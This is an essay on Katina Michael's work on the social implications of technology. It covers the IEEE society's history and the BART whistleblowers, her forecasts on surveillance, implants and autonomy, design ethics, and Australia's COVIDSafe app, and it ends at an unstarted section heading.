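# Katina Michael on the social implications of technology and how engineers should study them

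## How engineers came to study the social effects of their work

Katina Michael is a professor at the University of Sydney Business School who studies how new technologies affect the people who live with them. She argues that engineers should work out the social, ethical and legal effects of a system while they are still designing it. Researchers call these effects the social implications of technology, and the engineering profession has had a group for people who study them since 1972.

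The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) is an international professional body that publishes journals and technical standards. IEEE's *Social implications of Technology* defines social implications as the effects a technology has on people, institutions and cultures beyond its technical function. For instance, a city installs cameras to manage traffic, and the police later use them to watch protests. Such effects may appear only years after the equipment is installed.

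A socio-technical system is a technology together with the people, organisations and rules that it depends on and affects. A supermarket self-checkout is one example. It works only because shoppers have learned to use the scanner, an assistant clears the errors, and someone makes the age checks that the law requires for wine. *Socio-Technical Theory* (Abbas and Michael, 2023) traces the idea to British coal mining. In the early 1950s, researchers at the Tavistock Institute in London concluded that they could not understand how miners worked together without knowing the engineering in detail. They proposed joint optimisation, which means fitting the social and technical parts to each other and accepting that the best whole may require each part to fall short of its own best. Practice lagged well behind the theory. Abbas and Michael cite a 1982 review of more than 130 experiments, very few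 of which had redesigned any technology. Most had rearranged the workers around existing machines.

ELSI stands for ethical, legal and social implications, studied together. For a heart monitor that sends readings from a patient's home to a clinic, they include whether the patient can refuse to share the data, who is liable if nobody acts on an alert, and what happens to patients without a reliable internet connection. In a talk abstract in IEEE SSIT's *Katina Michael Biography and Abstracts* (2026), Michael says that young medical-device companies often leave such questions for the compliance stage, when they could use them to shape the product.

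### A committee inside the IEEE

By the late 1960s many engineers had become uneasy about what they were helping to build. Clinton Andrews, a former president of the IEEE's society for this field, lists nuclear war, pollution and unsafe products among the worries of the time in IEEE SSIT's *Fifty Years of Good Trouble* (2022). In February 1972 more than 600 IEEE members petitioned for a group of their own. Kaufman writes in *A brief sketch of CSIT's history* (1977) that they wanted it to make engineers more sensitive to the impact of their technology and to find ways to "predict and evaluate that impact". Prediction has turned out to be the harder part of that work.

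The IEEE's Technical Activities Board voted on 24 June 1972 to create the Committee on Social Implications of Technology, which published its first newsletter that December. (Some histories, including IEEE SSIT's *SSIT Records Archive*, date the committee to 1971, perhaps counting from when its founders began to organise.) One founder, Stephen Unger, who taught computer science and electrical engineering at Columbia University, soon found the committee a cause in the case of three engineers who had lost their jobs in California a few weeks after the petition.

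### The Bay Area Rapid Transit case

Bay Area Rapid Transit, or BART, is a rail network around San Francisco Bay. Its planners wanted computers and track signals to drive the trains at up to 80 miles an hour, ninety seconds apart. They hired a consortium of three engineering firms, known as PBTB, to design the system and manage its construction. In 1967 Westinghouse won the contract for automatic train control. Hickman (1994) points out in *A Comparable Systems Analysis of San Francisco's BART* that Westinghouse was the lowest bidder and that nobody had tested or demonstrated its design.

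Unger's *Max Blankenzee, Robert Bruder, and Holger Hjortsvang* is the standard account of what followed. He worked by correspondence and from more than forty documents, did not interview the participants, and plainly sided with the engineers.

Holger Hjortsvang, a systems engineer in BART's maintenance section, spent ten months with the Westinghouse group responsible for train control and came to doubt that the system would work. From April 1969 he sent his superiors five memorandums. In one report he predicted that, in full operation, a failure would stop a train every three and a half hours on average. He also objected that BART had no group able to oversee the work. Max Blankenzee, a programmer who joined him in 1971, watched the computer fail repeated simulator tests. The tests began in June that year and the first success came on 18 October, according to *Integrating perspectives from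 engineering ethics into the study of technology* (Konstantis and Tsakalakis, 2024), which draws on newspapers of the time. Robert Bruder, an electrical engineer in the construction section, thought that BART and PBTB were supervising installation and testing badly, and that the opening dates BART gave the public were fantasy.

All three told their managers. The managers replied vaguely, never in writing, and warned them about getting a reputation as troublemakers. In November 1971 the engineers bypassed their managers and gave written material to Daniel Helix, a member of BART's board of directors. They hoped he would get management's attention quietly. Hjortsvang later told Friedlander, a writer for the magazine *IEEE Spectrum*, that he had thought the worst outcome would be for Helix to go public.

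The dispute became public anyway. Unger writes that Helix released it to the press. According to Konstantis and Tsakalakis, Helix said it became public automatically once a hearing was scheduled. At an open meeting on 24 February 1972, a consulting engineer presented the criticisms, PBTB and Westinghouse defended their work, and the board backed management by ten votes to two.

BART's managers then looked for Helix's informants. The engineers falsely denied going to him, which later weakened their case in court. On 2 and 3 March, management told them to resign and, when they refused, fired them without giving written reasons.

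Passenger service began on 11 September 1972. On 2 October, a train sped up when it should have been slowing down for Fremont station, at the end of the line. It overran the station and crashed, injuring several passengers.

*Reliability Improvement of BART Train Control* (Turner, 1978) describes how BART controlled the speed of its trains. A transmitter beside the track sent a coded signal through the rails, and circuits on the train decoded it into one of a handful of speed commands. Each command activated a reference oscillator, and the train compared its actual speed with that reference. If the reference was wrong, the train would adjust to the wrong speed. Friedlander (1973), in *Bigger bugs in Bart?*, attributes the accident to a failed crystal oscillator, while Unger, in *Bay Area Rapid Transit Case*, blames a short circuit in a transistor. These may well be the same fault described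 at two levels of detail.

Hickman found that a 1971 hazard analysis of the train-control equipment had identified the possibility of this kind of failure, in which a train acts on a higher speed command than it should. PBTB had not followed this up by the time of the crash.

I would put more weight on that hazard analysis than on the memorandums.

 

Several later inquiries, including one for the state legislature, broadly confirmed the three engineers' warnings about unreliable equipment, poor testing and missing oversight. But Unger does not report that the engineers predicted a train would get its speed command wrong, a danger the hazard analysis had identified before any passengers boarded.

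The BART engineers took their criticisms to their managers and to the board, which gave the criticisms a public hearing. But nobody who received them had both the competence to judge a technical warning and the independence to act on it. According to Hickman's history, BART employed only one engineer until the late 1960s, who had previously consulted for PBTB. Neither organisation had safety, reliability or systems engineers on the project until the early 1970s. BART's small safety group was part of the operations department, which was under heavy political pressure to open the line. In May 1972 BART moved the group to the finance department, which freed it from that pressure but separated it from anyone who understood the trains. BART didn't have an independent safety department until July 1975.

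Fixing the design afterwards was slow. Westinghouse made two rounds of modifications in response to Fremont, and more followed. In 1978 Turner reported that BART was still keeping trains a full station apart, about two miles on average, because the system sometimes could not locate them. His own group improved reliability partly by working out how far each component could drift before the equipment failed its tests. He remarks that this is easiest to do during manufacturing, which is perhaps the most direct support for early analysis in this case.

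Social effects are harder to foresee than safety problems, though. BART's planners also predicted that the network would relieve congestion and draw development back into central Oakland and San Francisco. Hickman reports that it did little of either, and that in 1975 it carried about 133,000 riders a day against a forecast of 260,000. An engineer can find a bad speed command by checking the circuits, but no hazard analysis of the train control would have revealed the low ridership.

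### From the newsletter to a society

Unger published his account in the committee's newsletter in September 1973. In March 1974 the committee asked the IEEE's directors to intervene for the three engineers and to set up permanent support for others in their position. The directors filed a brief in the engineers' lawsuit in January 1975, urging the court to treat the protection of public safety as an implied term of every engineer's contract, so that firing someone for honouring it would be a breach. No court ruled on the argument in this case. The engineers had sued for $885,000 but settled for a reported $75,000, because they were short of money and would have had to explain their false denial.

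The case influenced the IEEE more than the law. Herkert and Andrews (2023), in *Remembering an Ethical Engineering Advocate*, trace the IEEE's 1974 code of ethics partly to Unger's article. In 1978 the IEEE began letting members appeal for help if an employer punished them for ethical conduct, and the committee gave Hjortsvang, Blankenzee and Bruder its first Award for Outstanding Service in the Public Interest, with $750 each. Unger helped set up an IEEE ethics hotline in the 1990s, but Herkert and Andrews report that a backlash among the directors shut it down. BART now has an inspector general with a 24-hour hotline for employees, according to BART OIG's *Whistleblower*.

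The committee meanwhile wanted to become a full society, and circulated a second petition in 1980. The IEEE's Executive Committee gave conditional approval in January 1981. One condition was a check that the new body would not encroach on the roles of other IEEE units (*News, notes, and comments*, 1981). Final approval came on 6 June 1981 (Bogumil, *Social implications of technology*, 1981). The IEEE Society on Social Implications of Technology (SSIT) began work in 1982 and launched *IEEE Technology and Society Magazine* that March.

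### Michael as engineer, academic and editor

Michael came to the field from a job as a pre-sales engineer at the telecommunications manufacturer Nortel Networks, which she held from 1996 to 2001 while working on her doctorate. The job took her to many countries, especially in Asia, that were then deregulating their telephone markets. She later worked at the University of Wollongong in Australia and at Arizona State University, where she held posts in a school of computing and a school for the study of innovation. At Sydney she is professor of strategy, innovation and technology and directs an MBA in technology and digital strategy. IEEE SSIT's biography describes her as an advocate of public interest technology, meaning technology designed and governed for the common good with the participation of the people it affects.

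She edited *IEEE Technology and Society Magazine* from 2011 to 2017 and was the founding editor of a research journal, *IEEE Transactions on Technology and Society*, from 2020 to 2025. An editor in a small field influences what its members read and debate. A special section can turn one researcher's term into a shared topic. The magazine planned one for summer 2010, the year before she became editor, on uberveillance, M. G. Michael's word for surveillance by devices embedded in the body. An editor can also bring in people whom engineers would not normally read. In December 2014, Katina Michael interviewed Lazar Puhalo, a retired Orthodox archbishop, for the magazine.

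A new journal also gives academics somewhere to publish work that a conventional engineering journal might reject as off-topic. In 2021 the *Transactions* published a paper by Michael, Roba Abbas and another colleague on socio-technical design for public interest technology. In small fields, editors are often among the main authors too, so it can be hard to separate reporting a field's agenda from setting it. It is harder to establish whether any of this reaches the engineers who design products, since people who subscribe to such a magazine are presumably interested already.

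In late 2011, SSIT was invited to contribute to the centennial issue of the *Proceedings of the IEEE*, which gave it a chance to reach the journal's readers in every field of engineering. Michael and four other members wrote the paper, the 2012 overview, in two months that she describes as intense in her 2012 editorial, *Social Implications of Technology*.

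## What the 2012 overview reviewed and predicted

*Social Implications of Technology: The Past, the Present, and the Future*, the thirty-page overview, came out in May 2012. Its lead author, Karl D. Stephan of the engineering school at Texas State University, also wrote a two-page introduction, *Prolog to the Section on Social Implications of Technology* (2012). Michael is the second of the five authors. The other three are Laura Jacob, Emily Anesta and M. G. Michael, who had been studying implants with Katina Michael for years. The five made the forecasts jointly, so it would be a mistake to quote them as Michael's own.

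According to the abstract, the authors review what SSIT had contributed since 1982, then discuss the outlook for military and security systems, mobile, wearable and pervasive computing, implants, and hardware that might one day simulate a human mind. They find good and bad in most of these. The subtitle of Michael's 2012 editorial about the paper reflects this balance. It is "Il buono, il brutto, il cattivo", the Italian title of the western *The Good, the Bad and the Ugly*.

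This balance makes the forecasts hard to refute. The abstract gives no dates or quantities for them, and a prediction that a technology "may" have good and bad consequences is consistent with almost any outcome. The direction of each forecast is easier to check.

### Military and security technology

Stephan and his co-authors expected that these technologies "may become more autonomous with less human intervention", for better and worse. The abstract doesn't explain the benefits or harms. Supporters of autonomy usually argue that it keeps soldiers out of danger and reacts faster than a person can, while critics usually argue that this speed leaves people less time to notice a mistake.

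Michael described a related weakness when the film-maker Jordan Brown interviewed her in about 2013 for a documentary (Brown, *Katina Michael*). She was talking about emergencies such as fires, where sensors feed a system that recommends what to do next. She accepted that this could help people make the right decision in time, but she worried that programmers choose the system's options in advance and can't think of everything. A system that looks exhaustive may therefore lack the option the situation calls for.

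A similar question has arisen in military targeting. Technology and Society's *Automated Warfare and Civilian Harm* (2026) discusses a strike on a school in Minab, in southern Iran. According to its summary, errors may spread quickly through a chain of decisions as armed forces rely more on algorithms to analyse intelligence. The errors could start with outdated information, a flawed database or automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output over other evidence. The summary doesn't state that software chose the school.

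The forecast got the direction right. Weapons themselves have moved the same way, partly because of jamming. In Ukraine, both sides have used drones whose software steers them over the last stretch to a target after the radio link to the pilot fails. But human intervention can also shrink while a person still approves every strike, which a count of weapons that fire without permission would miss. An officer who has a few seconds to check a list of targets, and who has rarely seen the list be wrong, adds little judgement.

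### Mobile, wearable and pervasive computing

Pervasive computing means putting computers into everyday objects and places, so that people use them without thinking of them as computers. The authors called this, along with mobile and wearable computing, "current trends", and found both dangers and opportunities in them. Michael's interview with Brown is a better guide to their reasoning than the abstract, though she speaks only for herself in it.

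Michael started with what the devices do for people. A delivery company can send its drivers the shortest route, and street sensors can alert them to congestion. A washing machine can signal when it needs maintenance. To provide these services, the devices have to send back data. A phone that connects to a Wi-Fi access point reveals roughly where its owner is, and a password identifies the owner. The service provider logs both, along with what the person searches for, watches and buys. It can then combine records from a desktop computer in the morning with those from a smartphone later in the day. She argued that the combined record is far more revealing than the list of purchases that earlier data mining relied on.

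The same data gives employers more control. Michael expected companies to know where their employees were at every moment and to use this to run more efficiently. She objected that people break under this kind of pressure.

Brown objected that consumers like the convenience and accept the trade. Michael answered that most people lose nothing noticeable, while a few lose a great deal. Her example was a stolen credit card that the thief uses at an escort service. The card company refunds the money and treats it as a cost of doing business, but the cardholder can't get the entry removed from the statement, where it has caused a row at home. I find this more persuasive than the general complaint about privacy, because it explains how surveillance can be both popular and harmful.

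Of the four outlooks, this one has held up best, but it was also the easiest to predict because the trends were already under way. Phones and watches that record their owners' movements are ordinary consumer goods. In January 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission finalised an order that bars the data broker Gravy Analytics from selling sensitive location data, with exceptions for national security and law enforcement. The order was needed because location data does not stay with the companies that first collect it.

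Particular products were harder to predict. Michael's example of a wearable was Google's digital glasses, which the company stopped selling to consumers in January 2015. Camera glasses from other companies have since sold in the millions.

### Uberveillance and implants

The authors were most definite about implants. They wrote, without a "may", that they "foresee major social implications" in the growing variety and sophistication of these devices, which would lead to cyborgs and human-machine hybrids. Two of the five authors had also spent more time on implants than on any other subject.

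M. G. Michael coined the word uberveillance in 2006, while teaching at the University of Wollongong, and the Macquarie Dictionary added an entry in 2008. It refers to surveillance from inside the body, by an implant that is always on and, unlike a phone, can't be left at home. Besides the loss of privacy, there is a danger of misinterpretation, because the implant would record where people go but not why. It could show that a man spent an hour in a hospital without showing whether he was a patient or a visitor, and an insurer might guess wrong.

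Katina Michael told the early history of these devices in *Go "Get Chipped"* (2017). In 1997 the artist Eduardo Kac injected a chip above his left ankle as a performance and registered himself on a database for pets. A year later Kevin Warwick, a professor of cybernetics at the University of Reading, had a transponder implanted. Transponder readers in his department's corridors tracked him, and his lights and computer switched on when he entered his office. Nortel, where Michael then worked, was one of the sponsors. In 2002 Warwick had surgeons implant an array of a hundred electrodes in a nerve in his left arm.

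Companies then tried to sell chips to the public. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, Applied Digital Solutions and its successors promoted an identity chip for the upper arm, and in 2004 US regulators approved it for linking patients to their health records. The company argued that a first responder could scan an unconscious person and learn about diabetes or an allergy to penicillin. But some of the best-known uses had little to do with medicine. Baja Beach Club chipped customers at its venues in Rotterdam and Barcelona, who could then use the chip to pay, and a few employees at Citywatcher.com volunteered for chips.

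That shift concerned Michael most. She did not object to pacemakers, which have been in use since the 1960s. She told Brown that the question arises when people take biomedical devices into everyday life "for convenience as opposed to need". A patient with a failing heart has a much stronger reason to accept the risks of an implant than a nightclub customer does. The scholars Monahan and Wall describe the risks of radio-frequency chips, which return an identifying number when a reader is close by. A chip that identifies a hospital patient also gives others a new way to steal the patient's identity or follow them secretly, and it shifts power to whoever holds the scanner.

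Few people took up the offer. Michael reports that several attempts in 2007 to chip people with Alzheimer's disease in care homes did not go ahead on any scale. In August 2017 she asked a room of more than fifty engineers, entrepreneurs and academics whether they would get chipped, and four raised their hands. She contrasted this with a survey of 10,000 people for PricewaterhouseCoopers, in which 70 per cent said they would consider treatments to enhance their brain and body if it improved their job prospects. She told her audience to challenge such claims. The two figures don't really conflict, because "treatments" could include a pill, the survey answer was conditional on better job prospects, and people who would consider a treatment might not volunteer for it.

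Enthusiasts had doubts too. A column in IEEE Technology and Society Magazine (2019) cites Andreas Sjöström, who posted a video in January 2016 of himself boarding a flight with a chip implant. In December 2017 he published a post titled "NFC chip implants are a bad idea". (NFC is the short-range radio that contactless payment cards use.)

Medical implants have advanced much as the authors expected. In January 2024 Neuralink put its first brain implant into a person, a paralysed man who used it to move a cursor on a screen. Chips for convenience have advanced far less. One likely reason is that phones offered the same functions first. People can use a phone to pay for things and open doors, and they can replace it without surgery. A phone can also be located almost anywhere, whereas Warwick's transponder could locate him only where someone had installed readers.

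Whether uberveillance has arrived therefore depends on how the word is defined. Under the 2006 definition, which requires a device inside the body, it has arrived for only a small number of people. But Michael and Brown were already using the word more loosely, for a society in which companies combine location, identity, video and images into a single view of a person, which doesn't require an implant. M. G. Michael also moved toward a looser meaning in *The Paradox of the Uberveillance Equation* (2016), where he wrote of an "Internet of Things and People" in which individuals might become the most important node. Under the looser meaning, the forecast has largely come true, but that meaning leaves out the feature that made implants seem distinctive, which is that people can't put them down.

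### Minds in hardware

In the last and most speculative forecast, the authors raise the possibility that engineers could simulate a human mind in hardware and transfer it there. They write that this may lead to "a transhumanist future in which humanity redesigns itself". Transhumanism is the view that people should use technology to change their bodies and minds far beyond human limits. The abstract ends with the idea that "technology would become society".

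The phrase is easiest to understand by comparison with the usual idea of a socio-technical system, in which people and machines affect each other but remain distinct. An engineer can then ask what a device will do to the people who use it. But if the people themselves run on hardware that someone designed, the designer is deciding what they will be like, perhaps including what they will want. It's hard to see how the designer could consult the affected public about that, since the design would partly determine their answer.

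Getting there would take several steps, and the abstract treats two of them, simulating a mind and transferring one, as the same step. A perfect simulation would create a copy in the machine and leave the original person where they were. Better hardware won't settle the philosophical question of whether the copy is the same person.

The first step is also a long way from complete. In 2024 researchers published a wiring diagram of an adult fruit fly's whole brain, which has about 140,000 neurons, compared with about 86 billion in a human brain. A wiring diagram leaves out much of what a simulation needs, such as how strongly each connection acts and how it changes with experience. The forecast had no date, so these gaps don't show that it is wrong, but so far there is little to test it against.

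### The missing forecast

Artificial intelligence appears in neither the abstract nor the index terms of the 2012 overview, though the index terms include human-robot interaction, wearable computing and cyborgs. This is evidence only about emphasis, since the thirty-page paper may cover topics that its abstract and index terms omit. The overview also came out a few months before the neural network that set off the deep learning boom won its image-recognition contest in autumn 2012.

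Michael's comments to Brown the following year suggest that she did not expect much from the technology. She said that a large group of people from many disciplines could reach decisions in a way that she did not think "alleged artificial intelligence" could replicate. Her reason was that programmers fix a system's options in advance. This was a fair description of many automated systems at the time, but it doesn't fit current AI models, which write software and prove theorems that no programmer listed for them. She was more accurate about employment. She noted that labour is usually more than 40 per cent of a company's running costs, which gives managers a constant reason to replace people with machines, and she asked who would retrain the workers.

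The authors foresaw more autonomous machines, at least in the armed forces, but they do not seem to have predicted a single general-purpose system that soldiers, office workers and schoolchildren would all use.

### Distant futures and present harms

A critic could say that surveys like this draw attention to cyborgs and simulated minds while people are suffering from technology that already exists. Monahan and Wall go further and argue that surveillance of the body gains momentum from talk about the future, because sellers present the systems as necessary and inevitable and attract generous funding for revolutionary results. If so, a scholar who warns that implants are coming may help the people selling them by reinforcing the claim that they are inevitable.

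In *A Brief Overview of Non-Medical Implants between 2013-2017*, Michael recalls conversations with people from Ericsson and from In-Q-Tel, a firm that invests in technology for US intelligence agencies. In 2010, the In-Q-Tel employee told her and her colleagues that their subject was the future. She took such encounters as informal confirmation that their research was on the right track. They are weak evidence, because people whose employers invest in a technology tend to believe in it.

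Michael's work on implants was mostly about things that had already happened. In 2010 she interviewed the IT manager who had built the payment application for Baja Beach Club, and the consultant to Citywatcher.com. She could ask them what they had done, at a stage when few people had chips and it would have been easy to change course. She also discussed present harms. When Brown offered her a question about drones, she said she would rather talk about Bangladesh, Nepal and India. She described garment workers whose employers time them by the second, and suicides at factories that make parts for well-known electronics brands.

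This reply works well for implants and wearable computing, but much less well for the simulation of minds, because there was no deployment to study and no one to interview.

It also leaves open whether early warnings change anything. Technology and Society's *Is the AI "Revolution" the Latest Example of Technological Change Driving History?* (2026) asks which warnings lead to constructive action and which ones people ignore. A European Union advisory group adopted an ethics opinion on implants in March 2005, when very few people had a chip for non-medical reasons. Such chips have stayed rare, as the critics hoped, but the four raised hands in Sydney suggest this is simply because most people never wanted one.

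## How social, ethical and legal analysis enters the design process

A warning from outside a company usually arrives after its engineers have made their main decisions. In her abstract for IEEE SSIT, Michael complains that medical technology startups often treat ELSI as "downstream compliance risks rather than upstream design opportunities". That is, they address ELSI when a regulator or a hospital starts asking for paperwork, instead of while the founders are still deciding what to build.

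Pieced together from that abstract and her joint papers, her argument runs roughly like this:

1. Design choices carry values, because they affect who benefits, who bears the risk and who can object.
2. Those choices are cheapest to change early.
3. The people a system affects know things about its use that its engineers don't.
4. So engineers should analyse ELSI together with those people, while they are still designing.

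The home heart monitor's designers must choose how irregular a heartbeat has to be before the monitor alerts a nurse. A low threshold catches more emergencies but produces more false alarms, and nurses who get many false alarms start to ignore them. Raising the threshold reduces the false alarms but leaves more of the risk with the patient. The threshold is easy to change in the first month of the project, but once regulators have approved the device and hospitals have trained staff, changing it may require new trials and more training. A night nurse can also tell the designers how many alerts she can handle on a shift, which they couldn't work out from the circuit diagram.

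According to the abstract, startups that do this early also earn trust faster, deal with regulators more smoothly and grow with fewer risks, but it gives no figures. Even a correlation would be hard to interpret, because well-run companies are probably better at handling both ethics and regulation.

The argument also assumes that a team can see the important effects early enough to act on them. The standard reason for doubting this is the Collingridge dilemma, which David Collingridge described in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, it is easy to change, but nobody knows what harm it will do. By the time the harm is clear, people and businesses depend on the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive.

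In a 2021 article on IEEE SSIT's website, Jeremy Pitt, Michael and Roba Abbas describe one reason foresight fails, a "social quantum effect" in which adding a technology to a social system changes the system itself. A forecast based on how people behaved before the technology arrived may therefore be wrong about how they will behave with it.

The dilemma limits what a team can learn from early analysis, but the analysis is still useful because some effects, like the false alarms, are visible from the start. For the rest, Collingridge advised keeping technologies easy to correct. A team can do that, for instance, by storing data in a form it can delete or by setting a date on which the system shuts down unless someone renews it.

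### The steps in practice

Michael and her colleagues have published several versions of the practice, which mostly start the same way. In *Public Interest Technology for Innovation in Global Development*, Abbas, Michael, Davlembayeva and colleagues (2024) give ten recommendations for launching a project. The first is to list the direct and indirect stakeholders. For the heart monitor, the patient and the nurse are direct stakeholders, while a partner who wakes up whenever the alarm sounds is an indirect one. The team then works out who can take part, given its time and money.

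The next step is co-design, which means designing a system with the people who will use it or be affected by it. In *Co-Designing the Future With Public Interest Technology* (2021), Abbas, Hamdoun, Abu-Ghazaleh and colleagues, including Michael, say that teams should design "with" stakeholders and not "for" them. Engineers and lawyers contribute their training, and local people their experience of living with the problem. The designers stay involved until the community can manage on its own. This requires much more of a company than a focus group does, since focus groups usually react to a product the company has already chosen.

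Abbas and Michael acknowledge that co-design may widen the gap between participants when they can't reach a consensus. In ASU News' *Developing public interest technology for the future*, Michael criticises the "build and they will come" mentality, but also says researchers are still struggling to find meaningful ways to collect what communities know.

The team then tries to anticipate misuse and side effects, which Michael calls foresight planning in her abstract. Her list of things to consider includes bias, data handling, the division of responsibility, and protections for vulnerable users. For the monitor, the team would ask who else might want the readings, such as an insurer or an abusive former partner, and what happens if an alert arrives when the clinic is closed.

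Social, ethical and legal analysis helps only if it changes the design. Abbas, Pitt and Michael's 2021 paper, *Socio-Technical Design for Public Interest Technology*, offers a framework for connecting analysis to design. As Abbas and Michael summarise it, the framework covers the stages and activities of design, the setting in which people will use the technology, and the values at stake. Under the 2024 recommendations, teams adapt the framework by having participants pick out the elements that matter in their setting, add any that are missing, and agree on what would count as an acceptable outcome.

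Testing and review come last. Abbas and Michael describe ETHICS, a method the British researcher Enid Mumford developed to give workers influence over the design of their own computer systems. Its six-stage version starts with a diagnosis of needs and ends with an evaluation of the system in use and a written record of the lessons. A bench test of the heart monitor would show whether it detects an irregular heartbeat, but only a trial on a real ward would show whether anyone responds at night.

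These ten recommendations come from a workshop and earlier projects. They are sensible, but the paper that presents them states that they have not been validated.

### COVIDSafe

Australia's contact-tracing app, COVIDSafe, went through some version of most of these steps but identified almost no contacts. The government launched it on 26 April 2020. Phones running the app exchanged coded identifiers over Bluetooth when they were near each other. If a user tested positive for COVID-19, a health official asked for consent to upload the phone's records to a central store. State contact tracers could then use the records to look for people who might have caught the virus.

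Abbas and Michael examined the social side of the app around its launch. That April, they pointed out in *The Conversation* that it would not log users' locations but would reveal whom they spent time with. Australia had based COVIDSafe on Singapore's app, TraceTogether, and later in 2020 Abbas and Michael compared the two in *COVID-19 Contact Trace App Deployments*, an article for *IEEE Consumer Electronics Magazine*.

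The central store is an example of a design choice that reflects values. In May 2020 Apple and Google released an alternative in which the phones did the matching themselves and warned their owners directly. This gave users more privacy but gave contact tracers no information. Australia kept the central store and relied on legal safeguards. The government commissioned a privacy assessment before the launch, and in May Parliament made it a crime to use the data for most purposes other than contact tracing or to force anyone to install the app.

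The technical side was weaker. iPhones restricted Bluetooth for apps running in the background, a problem Singapore had already run into. The Australian government's own tests around the time of the launch found that locked iPhones communicated poorly.

Millions of people signed up anyway. The Australian Department of Health's *Second report on the operation and effectiveness of COVIDSafe* (2021) counts 7,763,991 registrations by 15 November 2021. But the app was useful only when someone who tested positive uploaded their data, and the official reports show how rarely that happened:

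| Period | Users who uploaded data |
| --- | --- |
| 26 April 2020 to 15 May 2021 | 779 |
| 16 May to 15 November 2021 | 13 |
| 16 November 2021 to 16 August 2022 | 0 |

These 792 uploads produced 2,829 potential close contacts, according to the Australian Department of Health and Aged Care's *Fourth and final report on the operation and effectiveness of COVIDSafe* (2023). HR Career's *COVIDSafe "rarely" helps*, quoting the first official report, gives only 81 confirmed close contacts, including 17 that manual tracing had missed.

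The best independent evidence comes from New South Wales. *Effectiveness evaluation of digital contact tracing for COVID-19 in New South Wales* covered all 619 people over the age of 12 who had a confirmed, locally acquired infection there between May and November 2020. Public health staff identified more than 25,300 close contacts of these people, and the app added 17. In the University of Queensland's *The COVIDSafe app was designed to help contact tracers*, the researchers report that only 22 per cent of the infected people were using the app, and that 61 per cent of the contacts it flagged had no epidemiological link to a case. The app also detected just 15 per cent of the true close contacts that tracers had found by ordinary means. (That figure presumably covers only the contacts of app users, because 15 per cent of 25,300 would be far more people than the app found in the whole country.)

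When the government closed the app in August 2022, the health minister, Mark Butler, put its cost at more than A$21 million. That is about A$1.2 million for each of the 17 contacts, though this is a harsh measure because the government bought the app partly as insurance against a much larger outbreak.

The government itself made roughly that defence. The Australian Department of Health's *Report on the operation and effectiveness of COVIDSafe* (2021) says that the app was designed for a greater concentration of infection, and that low transmission and good manual tracing had limited the need for it. This explanation is reasonable for 2020, but the table gives evidence against it for 2021. Between May and November that year, the Delta variant infected well over 100,000 Australians, but only 13 people uploaded data. By then tracers were also relying on the check-in apps that people used at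 shops and restaurants. Omicron then infected millions, but health departments soon stopped tracing most individual contacts, so they had little use for the app's records.

Reviews of COVIDSafe came out late. The law required a report every six months, but the first appeared in July 2021, almost a year overdue according to Information Age's *10m COVIDSafe app pings just 779 cases*. The health department had also commissioned the consultancy Abt Associates to write *Evaluation of the Operation and Effectiveness of COVIDSafe* (March 2021), which became public through a freedom of information request. Pulse+IT, a trade publication, reports the evaluation's conclusion that the app was the correct tool given what people knew at launch. The state contact tracers whom Abt interviewed did not consider it highly effective.

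The closure went better. On 16 August 2022 the app stopped collecting data and the Australian Department of Health and Aged Care told users to uninstall it. The department had deleted all the data by 12 October, and the special law was automatically repealed on 16 November. The shutdown had been planned from the start, much as Collingridge would have advised.

COVIDSafe supports Michael's argument only in part. Early legal and ethical analysis gave Australians enforceable limits on the data and an orderly shutdown, but it didn't make the app useful. Nobody could have known in April 2020 how little virus would be circulating that winter, but the app's trouble with iPhones was foreseeable. More work with the contact tracers might also have shown how little the app would add to their interviews.

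### Public interest technology and the firms that borrow its language

Michael and her colleagues call this kind of work public interest technology, a fairly new label. Knodel, Balakrishnan and Chambers (2025), in *Shaping a Profession, Building a Community*, trace its growth to 2016, when five foundations, including Ford and MacArthur, set up $18 million in grants. A university network followed in 2019, and by 2024 it had at least 63 American members.

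In 2020 Arizona State University launched a master's degree in public interest technology with Michael as founding chair. Her author's note in IEEE Technology and Society Magazine (2021) describes it as the first of its kind in the world. ASU News' *Creating technology leaders to serve the public* describes an online course, open to people from any discipline, in which students assess new technologies, study why existing systems succeeded or failed, and learn to work with the people who use them. Michael said it would produce "more than engineering and computing brains".

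A company can adopt the same vocabulary without changing what it builds. *Co-Designing the Future With Public Interest Technology* gives the example of Jigsaw, a Google company that publicises its work on disinformation, censorship and violent extremism. The paper notes the irony that such claims have led people to ask who owns the software and data, and who decides what counts as a public benefit. In Times Higher Education's *Interview with Katina Michael* (2019), Michael said more bluntly that even humanitarian engineering can give large companies "a very convenient narrative" for entering an area and collecting more data.

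The field's vagueness makes this easier. Knodel and her co-authors, who work in public interest technology, interviewed leaders of advocacy organisations and found that the field was "both defined and plagued by its expansiveness". Under the 2024 recommendations, each project should agree on its own definition of the public interest. This is sensible for a village water project but offers little protection when the company that owns the product also chairs the meeting.

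A better test is whether the people who object can change or stop the project. Wong (2025), in *Towards Creating Infrastructures for Values and Ethics Work*, describes Francine, a user-experience worker at a large software company. She and her co-workers learned that one of the company's clients was involved in harming migrant families at a border and wanted help with its software. She and a colleague drafted a letter of objection. Her immediate manager seemed supportive, but a senior executive replied, in effect, that she should do her job. The company then hired an outside contractor to help the client.

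Francine had noticed an ethical problem and raised it, which is what most ethics training asks of people. Like the Bay Area Rapid Transit engineers, she had no authority to do more. Wong concludes that ethics tools for individual designers aren't enough, and that researchers should also try to change how companies make decisions. A master's degree has the same problem, because a graduate may know what to ask and still lack the power to act on the answer. Michael told Times Higher Education that students of hers who joined big corporations often lasted no more than about two years.

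### Social scientists in the laboratory

Erik Fisher, whom ASU News lists as one of the new degree's teachers, has tested early integration more directly. In the mid-2000s he joined a nanotechnology engineering laboratory at the University of Colorado. He wanted to know whether regular conversations with an outsider would change researchers' work as they did it. When a researcher faced a decision, Fisher asked what the opportunity was, what considerations were relevant, what the alternatives were and what might result.

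From 2009 he led a larger project, Socio-Technical Integration Research, which extended the method to about twenty laboratories in North America, Europe and Asia. Ten doctoral students each spent around twelve weeks in each of two laboratories, asking the same kinds of questions. The students reported that researchers became more aware of the social side of their choices and sometimes changed their experiments or safety practices.

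This is encouraging, because the changes came during ordinary technical work, when they were still easy to make. It also suggests that an outsider can be useful without predicting a technology's distant future. But the evidence is limited. The laboratories had agreed to take part, and the students who asked the questions also recorded the results. Each student studied two laboratories, which helped them compare research settings but couldn't show what would have happened without a visitor. Nor does a safer experiment show that the eventual product will treat its users better. There seems to be no study that follows similar products to market, some with early analysis and some without, and compares the harm they do.

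### Work done in secret

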